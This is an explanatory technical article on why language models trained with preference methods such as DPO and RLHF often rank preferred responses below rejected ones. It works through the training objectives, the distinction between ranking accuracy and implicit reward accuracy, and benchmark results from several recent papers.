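# Why language models trained on preferences rank responses poorly, and what ranking accuracy says about the text they generate

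## What preference training optimises and how its results are measured

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response people preferred, and adjust the model to favour responses of the preferred kind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined a range of publicly available models trained this way and found that most gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of the pairs in common datasets. This is lower than one would expect, although the same kind of training does improve the text that models write.

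Both facts can be true because "favours" has two meanings here. The training objective compares the model with an earlier version of itself, while a plain ranking compares two responses with each other.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response that already exists, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write a response, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a finished response, the program feeds the text in and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole response. Since the product is minute for anything longer than a phrase, researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

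log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of n tokens, and π is the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and here means the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

No term in the sum can be positive, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.2. A response of 40 tokens then has a log-probability of about −64, and a response of 60 tokens has one of about −97. The longer response is about a hundred trillion times less probable, even though its tokens are no harder to predict. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a variant of the training method described below, therefore divides the sum by the number of tokens. This gives the average log-probability per token, which does not fall merely because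 a response is longer.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response (written y_w, for the winner) and a rejected response (y_l, for the loser). Originally, both responses came from the model about to undergo preference training, and human labellers picked the better one. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets for methods that train directly on pairs now contain synthetic preferences, where a strong model rates the outputs of other models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on pairs whose chosen responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and whose rejected responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Such pairs are off-policy, meaning that they come from a fixed dataset or another model, and the model being trained (the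 policy) might never produce either response. On-policy responses are sampled from the current policy.

Labelling also loses information about how much raters disagreed. Chen and colleagues point out that the great majority of datasets use a single rater or release only the majority verdict. A pair that split the raters 55 to 45 then looks the same as a pair on which they all agreed.

To get from choices to numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

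P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The Bradley-Terry model constrains preferences more than it appears to. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The model then requires them to prefer A to C with a probability of about 0.778. Real preferences may not fit this constraint, but the model often works well enough in practice, and the standard derivations below all assume it.

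A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The trained reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a score rather than text.

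### The RLHF objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the labellers. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically one named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Without a restraint, the policy could drift to strange texts on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts:

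maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's responses. It is zero if the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a large β keeps the policy close to it.

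This problem has an exact solution, and the steps to it are short. Both terms average over the same responses, so for each prompt the task is to maximise the average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns that into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define

Z(x) = the sum, over all possible responses y, of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

If one multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), the results add up to one and form a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z(x), and the policy has no influence on log Z(x). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. Hence the optimal policy is

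π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. The reference probability remains in the formula as a factor, and for a pair of responses its effect is easy to isolate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum as a statement about the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response:

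gap under the optimal policy = gap under the reference model + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 adds 10 to the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen one by about 22,000. But the gap under the reference model can be much larger than 10, because differences accumulate over dozens or hundreds of tokens. If the chosen response starts more than 10 behind, it is still less likely than the rejected one at the optimum. So even a model that solves the RLHF objective perfectly may rank some chosen responses below the rejected ones.

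### How DPO turns the solution into a loss on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution and reads it backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly give, which is very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except the difference between their rewards, so the term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the optimal policy and the reference model alone. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of the unknown optimal one and fitted it to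 the observed choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. Unlike RLHF, DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It needs only four log-probabilities per pair, and developers can compute the two from the reference model once, in advance. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in several comparisons, but developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively because they are much simpler to run.

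The gradient of the loss, the direction in which each training step moves the model, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength varies from pair to pair in proportion to σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This weight is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, approaches 1 when the rejected response has much the higher one, and fades towards 0 as the margin grows in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in the "relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". An increase is a change from a starting point, and the starting point here is the reference model. Chen and colleagues make this visible by regrouping the terms of the reward margin:

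reward margin = β · ( gap under the policy − gap under the reference model )

The loss depends on how much training has changed the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response started out much less likely than the rejected one, the loss can therefore be low even when the chosen response is still less likely.

### Four measurements

Researchers assess the outcome of preference training with several numbers that have similar names and different meanings.

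| Measurement | What it compares | Whose responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The policy's likelihoods for the chosen and the rejected response, as sums or as averages per token | Fixed pairs from a dataset |
| Implicit reward accuracy | The change in each log-probability since the reference model | Fixed pairs from a dataset |
| Reward model accuracy | The scores that a separate reward model gives to the two responses | Fixed pairs from a dataset |
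| Win rate | A judge's preference between two responses to the same prompt | New responses from the policy, against those of a comparison model |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. The basic version compares summed log-probabilities, which puts chosen responses at a disadvantage because they are usually longer. Length-normalised ranking accuracy corrects for this by comparing the average log-probability per token. However, models generate text from their ordinary token probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised version. They report both versions but decline to recommend either as a measure of a model's quality. They study ranking accuracy because it motivated the design of many preference-training algorithms.

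Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Since β is the same positive number for both responses, the measure depends only on whether the chosen response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one since training began. The policy and reference model are normally identical before the first training step, so every implicit reward starts at zero and the measure does not reflect which response was originally likelier. Practitioners are most likely to see this accuracy because Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source program for running DPO, records it by default as "rewards/accuracies". The program also logs the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, but not ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is likelier. Researchers disagree about which of the two accuracies is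 more closely related to the text a model generates.

Reward model accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model, trained separately from the policy, scores in the right order. In an RLHF pipeline, one can compute it before training the policy. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reports this kind of accuracy. High accuracy is evidence about the signal that will guide the policy, but it does not show what the policy will learn from that signal.

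Win rate is the only one of the four measures that uses newly generated text. The policy and a comparison model answer the same prompts, and a human or machine judge picks the better response to each. Zhang and Ranganath define win rate as the average probability that the judge prefers the policy's response, taken over prompts and over responses drawn from both models. The more often the policy produces a response, the more that response counts. Accuracy on a fixed dataset lacks this weighting, since the pairs may be texts that the policy would hardly ever write. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, up to a rescaling of the judge's preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and the frequency with which a model gives each response. The proof takes those two requirements as premises. Other measures are also useful for studying how training changed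 the model, rather than how good the model is.

A win rate also depends on the judge, the comparison model and the prompts, so it is clear only when all three are specified. AlpacaEval 2, which Meng and colleagues used, has 805 prompts and used GPT-4 Turbo as both the comparison model and the judge. Because machine judges are known to favour long answers, the benchmark also publishes a length-controlled win rate. Claude 3 Opus had a raw win rate of 29.1% and a length-controlled win rate of 40.5%.

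### One pair, worked through

A single pair is enough to separate these measurements. Let β be 0.1, and let DPO change the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Chosen response (60 tokens) | Rejected response (40 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −132 | −68 |
| Log-probability after training | −126 | −72 |
| Average per token under the reference model | −2.2 | −1.7 |
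| Average per token after training | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Implicit reward after training | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Training has made the chosen response about 400 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 55 times less probable. The chosen response's implicit reward is now higher by a margin of 1.0, so the pair counts as correct in the implicit reward accuracy. The loss has dropped from 0.693, its value when the margin is zero, to 0.313. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.27, so the pair now influences the model roughly half as much as it did.

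Training has narrowed the gap in summed log-probability from −64 to −54, but the rejected response is still more than 10²³ times as probable as the chosen one. The difference in length explains only part of this gap, because the rejected response also has a higher average log-probability per token (−1.8 against −2.1). On a dataset full of such pairs, implicit reward accuracy would be 100% and ranking accuracy would be zero, with or without length normalisation. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where the policy's gap is better than the reference model's but still negative.

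The other two measurements cannot be calculated from the table. A separate reward model might rank either text higher, depending on its training. Measuring the win rate would require the policy to write a new answer to the prompt, which might not resemble either text.

Whether training fell short on this pair depends on the true share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 1.0 corresponds to a share of 73%. If that is the true share, the formula for the optimum gives a gap of −64 + 1.0/0.1 = −54, which is the policy's current gap. The policy then fully meets the RLHF objective on this pair, even though it ranks the responses in the wrong order. If the true share is higher, training fell short. A dataset with one label per pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

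## How accurately preference-trained models rank responses

Pairs like this one, in which the rejected response still ranks higher after training, are common. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Chen and colleagues scored 14 open models on six preference datasets. Four of the models had been trained on preferences: Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 7B DPO with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT with reinforcement learning. The other ten had not. They include the models that Zephyr and Tulu were before DPO, so we can compare those two before and after. All 14 date from early 2024 or earlier, and the largest have roughly 7 billion parameters.

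The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset, using the test split where one existed. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. The table gives the range across the four preference-trained models on five of the datasets. A separate table further down covers the sixth, AlpacaFarm.

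| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Chance | Length-normalised accuracy | Summed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | Crowdworkers comparing two model replies | 50% | 50.9–52.5% | 46.1–46.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Votes on Reddit comments | 50% | 42.5–45.3% | 23.1–24.2% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic pairs of model outputs | 50% | 56.6–95.1% | 75.4–79.6% |
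| StackExchange Preferences | Upvotes and accepted answers | Depends on the number of answers | 32.1–33.0% | 12.8–22.3% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings of four responses | 4.2% | 2.5–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

Accuracies on UltraFeedback are very low because the scoring is stricter. Each prompt in that dataset has four responses, and Chen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if its likelihoods put all four in the same order as GPT-4's ratings. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random guessing is right about 4% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. A score of 3% is therefore poor, but much closer to chance than it would be on pairs. All 14 models scored below chance. Ties may account for some of this, since the definition has no rule for responses with equal ratings. StackExchange questions with more than two answers also required an exact match.

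Synthetic Instruct is the exception to the low scores. Three of the four models ranked about 95% of its pairs correctly under per-token scoring. But GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, reached 81.5%, so most of that accuracy must come from something other than preference training.

DPO changed the length-normalised accuracy of Zephyr and Tulu by at most 1.4 points from their starting points on each of the six datasets, and their summed accuracy by at most 0.7. On HH-RLHF, length-normalised accuracy went from 49.5% to 50.9% for Zephyr and from 51.8% to 51.4% for Tulu. On Stanford Human Preferences, it went from 43.9% to 42.5% for Zephyr and from 44.4% to 45.3% for Tulu. Zephyr's preference training used pairs from UltraFeedback, yet its exact-match score on that dataset rose only from 2.7% to 3.5%.

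Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, training several pretrained models to imitate the chosen responses, and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They do not find this surprising, because a model trained only on chosen responses learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

### Why summed accuracy falls below one half

Most of the summed accuracies in the table are below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. The main reason is that chosen responses are usually longer, and summing log-probabilities over more tokens gives a lower total. If both responses in a pair average −1.5 per token, a chosen response of 120 tokens totals −180 and a rejected one of 100 tokens totals −150. The chosen response would need to average −1.25 per token to tie.

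A model that always ranked the shorter response higher would be right exactly as often as the chosen response is shorter. Something close to this seems to happen on Stanford Human Preferences, where each of the 14 models has a summed accuracy between 23.1% and 24.8%. GPT-2 scores 23.9% and Zephyr 23.4%. These models differ greatly in ability but score almost the same, so the result probably reflects the dataset more than the models.

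The per-token accuracies for that dataset are also below 50%, so length does not fully explain the low accuracy. Its labels favour comments that gathered more upvotes despite appearing later, and these may be less predictable per token than the earlier ones.

### What a perfectly trained model would score

Comparing these accuracies with 100% would be unfair, since even a policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly can leave a rejected response ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out the accuracy that such a policy would have, and called it the idealised ranking accuracy. The derivation takes the formula for the gap under the optimal policy and expresses the reward lead through the raters' preferences. Let α be the true share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, α = σ(reward lead), and solving for the lead gives log( α / (1 − α) ). Hence

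gap under the optimal policy = gap under the reference model + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) )

The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly when the right-hand side is positive. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that this policy ranks correctly. Computing it requires no training, only the reference model's log-probabilities, the value of β and the raters' votes.

If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response in a pair, the odds are 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy moves the gap by 11 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) in favour of the chosen response. A chosen response that starts 8 nats behind under the reference model therefore ends 3 nats ahead, while one that starts 20 nats behind ends 9 behind. The chosen response in the worked example above started 64 nats behind, so the optimal policy would rank it first only if more than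 99.8% of raters preferred it.

We can also fix the preference and work out how small β has to be. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) do this in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* for a training method that uses ranked lists instead of pairs. They prove that the optimal policy keeps the right order if, for every neighbouring pair of responses that the reference model ranks wrongly, β is no larger than the difference in optimal reward divided by the reference model's deficit. The pair with the smallest ratio therefore sets the limit. For the 64-nat deficit with 75% agreement, the same calculation requires a β of about 0.017 or less.

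Chen and colleagues computed the idealised accuracy on the validation split of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses with votes from four human raters. They used five values of β between 0.01 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum idealised accuracy. The alignment gap is the difference between observed and idealised accuracy, calculated here using the median idealised accuracy.

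| Model | Observed, length-normalised | Idealised (min / median / max) | Gap (points) | Observed, summed | Idealised (min / median / max) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 44 | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 57 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 57 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 19 | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 53 |
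| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 59 |

These figures exclude pairs on which the raters tied. Including them lowers the observed accuracies to 40–42% for per-token likelihoods and 35–36% for summed likelihoods, because the scoring then requires tied responses to have nearly equal likelihoods.

### How far the idealised figures can be trusted

The observed accuracies are simple counts, but the idealised ones depend on inputs that are partly guesses, so the size of the gap between them is much less certain than it appears in the table.

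Four votes give only a rough estimate of the true share of raters who prefer a response. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, four raters will agree unanimously about 16% of the time, and a majority will favour the less popular response about 18% of the time. A unanimous vote would also make the formula's result infinite, so Chen and colleagues replaced the zero share for the losing response with 0.001. With β = 0.1, a unanimous vote then moves the gap by 69 nats, whereas a true share of 60% would justify only 4. The researchers themselves warn against treating one person's choice as a certain preference and ask for more samples, but using four votes only reduces the problem.

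The choice of β matters even more. Its value was not known for many of the models, which is why there is a range. The formula adds a shift to the chosen response's side.

| β | Three of four raters agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 691 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 69 nats |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 5 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 10 | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats |

A larger β can only reduce the idealised accuracy, so the minimum belongs to β = 10 and the median to β = 1. That makes some of the summed figures hard to explain. Zephyr's starting model ranks 41.5% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by summed log-probability. To reach the reported minimum of 90%, a shift of at most 0.69 nats would have to correct nearly half of all pairs. One extra token with a probability of one half lowers a response's log-probability by that much, so the two responses in each of those pairs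 would need almost exactly the same likelihood. Yet Chen and colleagues report elsewhere, for another dataset, that the reference model can assign a much higher likelihood to the rejected response. The medians near 99% are hard to explain for the same reason, with a shift of 1.1 or 6.9 nats.

The length-normalised figures have a different weakness, because Chen and colleagues put per-token averages straight into a formula that applies to the probability of the whole response. If both responses have 200 tokens, a shift of 11 nats changes the per-token gap by only 0.055, but their calculation changes it by the full 11. Even 0.69 is a large shift in a per-token average, so the high idealised accuracies are unsurprising. If the responses differ in length, the normalising term Z(x) also no longer cancels.

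A smaller β strengthens the case for a gap. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when they tuned DPO for a comparison of training methods. At 0.01, even a three-to-one vote adds 110 nats, enough to overturn a large deficit. A perfectly optimised policy with such a β should rank far more than 54% of pairs correctly, though we can't say whether the figure is 85% or 99%. However, the formula assumes perfect training on the pairs being scored, so part of the gap may come from a failure to generalise to new pairs.

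### Measurements on newer models

Later work supports part of the finding. DPO-trained models from 2025 still average little better than chance on a demanding benchmark, and in a 2026 comparison DPO improved ranking only slightly. But accuracy depends heavily on the pairs tested, so "below 60%" no longer holds as a general description.

Deng and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared DPO with the length-normalised SimPO and with their own method, AMaPO, which strengthens the training signal on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. One of their tests was RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark that groups response pairs by style. The preferred response has the better style in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs and the worse style in hard pairs. The table shows the range across the four starting models.

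| Test | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, average | 53.2–55.8% | 54.9–56.9% | 55.5–58.6% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 89.6–91.6% | 86.1–89.0% | 85.7–91.4% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 55.4–58.7% | 57.8–60.2% | 59.2–62.6% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 12.9–18.7% | 17.8–23.5% | 15.9–25.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four splits | 60–87% | 76–95.7% | 77–96.5% |

The DPO models rank about nine in ten pairs correctly when style favors the better response, but fewer than one in five when it favors the worse one. This suggests they follow style far more than content. The high and low accuracies offset each other, so the average is 54%, close to what guessing would give. AMaPO only slightly changes how much the models rely on style over content.

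Deng and colleagues' UltraFeedback results are much higher than any that Chen and colleagues found on that dataset, but the tests are very different. Deng and colleagues scored pairs of responses instead of the exact order of four. Their four splits combine familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new models. In three of the splits, each pair consists of the best-rated and worst-rated responses to a prompt, which are easier to rank because they differ widely in quality.

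It is also unclear what the DPO figures measure, because Deng and colleagues do not specify whether the scores are sums, averages or implicit rewards. They define ranking accuracy by the likelihood of the whole response, but their analysis of SimPO and AMaPO uses averages per token and treats the two as equivalent. The two measures can rank responses differently when lengths differ. For example, a chosen response of 120 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token has a higher average than a rejected response of 100 tokens at −1.6, but a lower total (−180 versus −160). The difference between their results and the older ones is therefore not reliable evidence of progress.

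Haldar and colleagues avoided this doubt by scoring every response by its average log-probability per token. They also measured each model before training. For each prompt, taken from UltraFeedback, they generated five responses with different models and settings and ranked them with a reward model. They kept only the prompts for which responses adjacent in the ranking had clearly different scores. The test set has 369 prompts, each with ten pairs of responses.

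| Model | Pairs ranked correctly before training | After training on ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.6% | 54.0–56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.6% | 51.9–56.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 68.5–70.0% |

The largest model ranks more than two thirds of the pairs correctly, but it was almost as accurate before any preference training. At that point it reproduced the full order of five responses for only about 5% of prompts, compared with 0.8% by chance, which shows how strict exact-match scoring is.

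The ranges in the table cover methods that learn from whole lists. For ordinary DPO on pairs, Haldar and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. DPO raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.10 for the 0.5B model, from −0.04 to 0.04 for the 1.5B model and from 0.439 to 0.448 for the 7B model. Judging by other methods with similar correlations, the models ranked roughly 54%, 52% and 68% of pairs correctly after training. The two smaller models gained a few percentage points, and the 7B model gained less than one.

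The 7B result may not mean that larger models have learned what people prefer. Four of the five responses to each prompt came from Qwen models closely related to the ones under test, and a model tends to give high likelihood to text that resembles its own. This could raise or lower ranking accuracy. Before filtering, the responses from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B came last for about 80% of prompts. If the 1.5B base model gives those responses a high likelihood, that alone would lower its ranking accuracy, and might explain why it started out less accurate than the model a third of its size.

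## Why DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking

In the before-and-after comparisons, DPO raised ranking accuracy by a few points at most. Its loss can fall a long way while the rejected response stays likelier, because the reward margin is the sum of two parts and training can change only one of them. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio, the number of nats by which it favours the rejected response:

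c = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

reward margin = β · ( gap under the policy + c )

The ranking is correct when the gap under the policy is zero or more, but the loss depends on the gap plus c, a constant for each pair. The table shows one pair with c = 20 and β = 0.1.

| Gap under the policy | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | Rejected |
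| −15 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | Rejected |
| −10 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| −5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 | Rejected |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 | Equal |
| +5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.08 | Chosen |

When the two responses become equally likely, the loss on this pair has already fallen by 82%. The average loss over many pairs can fall sharply without any ranking changing. Suppose the preferred response starts 20 nats behind in half of a dataset's pairs and 20 nats ahead in the other half, and training gives every pair an implicit reward margin of 1.5. The average loss drops by 71% and implicit reward accuracy reaches 100%, but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

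### The loss at which the order becomes correct

Chen and colleagues turned this observation into an exact threshold. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

The proof uses the fact that −log σ(z) decreases as z grows. The loss is therefore at most −log σ(βc) exactly when the margin, β · (gap + c), is at least βc. Subtracting βc from both sides gives β · gap ≥ 0. Since β is positive, the gap must be zero or more, which is the definition of a correct ranking (a tie counts as correct). Each step works in reverse, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

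With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. To correct the ranking, it has to fall to 0.47 for a deficit of 5 nats, to 0.13 for 20 nats, and to 0.002 for 64 nats, the deficit in the earlier worked example. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and the threshold is above the starting loss. For example, if the chosen response starts 20 nats ahead, the loss could rise to 2.1 before the ranking became wrong.

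The theorem gives how low the loss on a given pair must go to correct its ranking, but not whether training will get it there. Chen and colleagues claim that even mild errors in the reference model make correction virtually impossible, but the algebra doesn't support a claim that strong, since training can easily reach a loss of 0.47 on a single pair. The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the error and with β.

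Other losses that compare the policy with a reference model have a similar problem. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, aims for a policy gap equal to the reference gap plus a constant, 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.1, the constant is 5 nats. When the preferred response starts 20 nats behind, the loss reaches zero at 15 nats behind and rises if the gap closes further. DPO with a single label per pair has no stopping point, since its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Yang and colleagues show that DPO comes closer to having a stopping point as β becomes very large. The loss divided by β approaches a hinge function, which is zero once the policy's gap exceeds the reference model's. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, its gap is negative, so the hinge can reach zero while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

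### How the updates fade

DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. After that, the weight depends only on how far the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses has moved since training began. A pair whose preferred response has gone from 20 nats behind to level gets the same weight as one whose preferred response has gone from 20 nats ahead to 40 ahead, although only the first pair still needs the update.

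Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the policy gap is −1, so the margin is 2. The weight has dropped to 0.12, but the policy still makes the rejected response nearly three times as likely as the chosen one.

A simplified calculation shows when the fading weight matters. Suppose a pair's gap grows at each step in proportion to its weight, and no other pair affects the gap. The number of steps needed to reach a margin m is then proportional to m + eᵐ − 1. If the weight stayed at 0.5, that expression would be 2m.

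| Deficit c | Weight when the order flips, β = 0.1 | Steps compared with a constant weight | Weight when the order flips, β = 0.01 | Steps compared with a constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.38 | 1.15 times | 0.49 | 1.01 times |
| 20 nats | 0.12 | 2.1 times | 0.45 | 1.05 times |
| 64 nats | 0.002 | 47 times | 0.35 | 1.2 times |

At β = 0.1, the fading weight hardly delays the correction of a small error but makes correcting a large one impractical. At β = 0.01, the fading matters little until the deficit reaches hundreds of nats. Yang and colleagues write that policies can become trapped in the region where the gap has improved but is still negative. This fairly describes pairs with a large βc. For other pairs, the weight is still substantial at the point where the order flips, so something else must keep them from reaching it.

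### What happened during training

Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs through DPO training on HH-RLHF. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with DPO. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they tried values of β from 0.01 to 10 and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. For Llama, they fixed β at 0.1 and trained for only one epoch to save computation.

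They then took 1,000 random pairs from the training data and sorted them into four groups by whether the model ranked them correctly before training and at a given step. The loss fell and the reward margin grew in every group except the pairs that went from right to wrong. Yet at the step with the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already in the right order.

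The 10% figure comes from one of the Pythia runs. Chen and colleagues plot the other eight runs without stating the percentage, and report that the main results held for all three models. The public Pythia 2.8B model ranks 46.6% of the training pairs correctly by summed log-probability. If a similar model corrected 10% of the rest, its accuracy would rise by only about five points, minus any loss from pairs that flipped from correct to incorrect.

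The model trained on these pairs, so a failure to generalise cannot explain the result. Ranking accuracy did rise substantially when training continued, but only long after the validation loss had begun to climb. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch. In practice, training therefore ends because the model has begun to overfit, while the losses on many pairs are still above the threshold. All nine runs used the same dataset, which Chen and colleagues name as a limitation.

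### Which pairs are hard to flip

With the theorem, we can find the difficult pairs before any training, using only the reference model's two log-probabilities for each pair. The pairs that the best checkpoints ranked correctly were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues printed some of the pairs with the largest deficits for Pythia 2.8B and some with very small ones. The table gives the loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over the three seeds. The weight, σ(−margin), can be computed from the loss as 1 − e^(−loss).

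| Chosen response | Deficit c | Loss after training | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 words on choosing a VPN service | 457.6 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| A list of some 20 bath toys | 423.4 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| A long answer on whether brainwashing is real | 418.7 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| A muddled reply about damaging a piano | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| A muddled reply about holidays in Austria | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
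| Advice on the skills a receptionist needs | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

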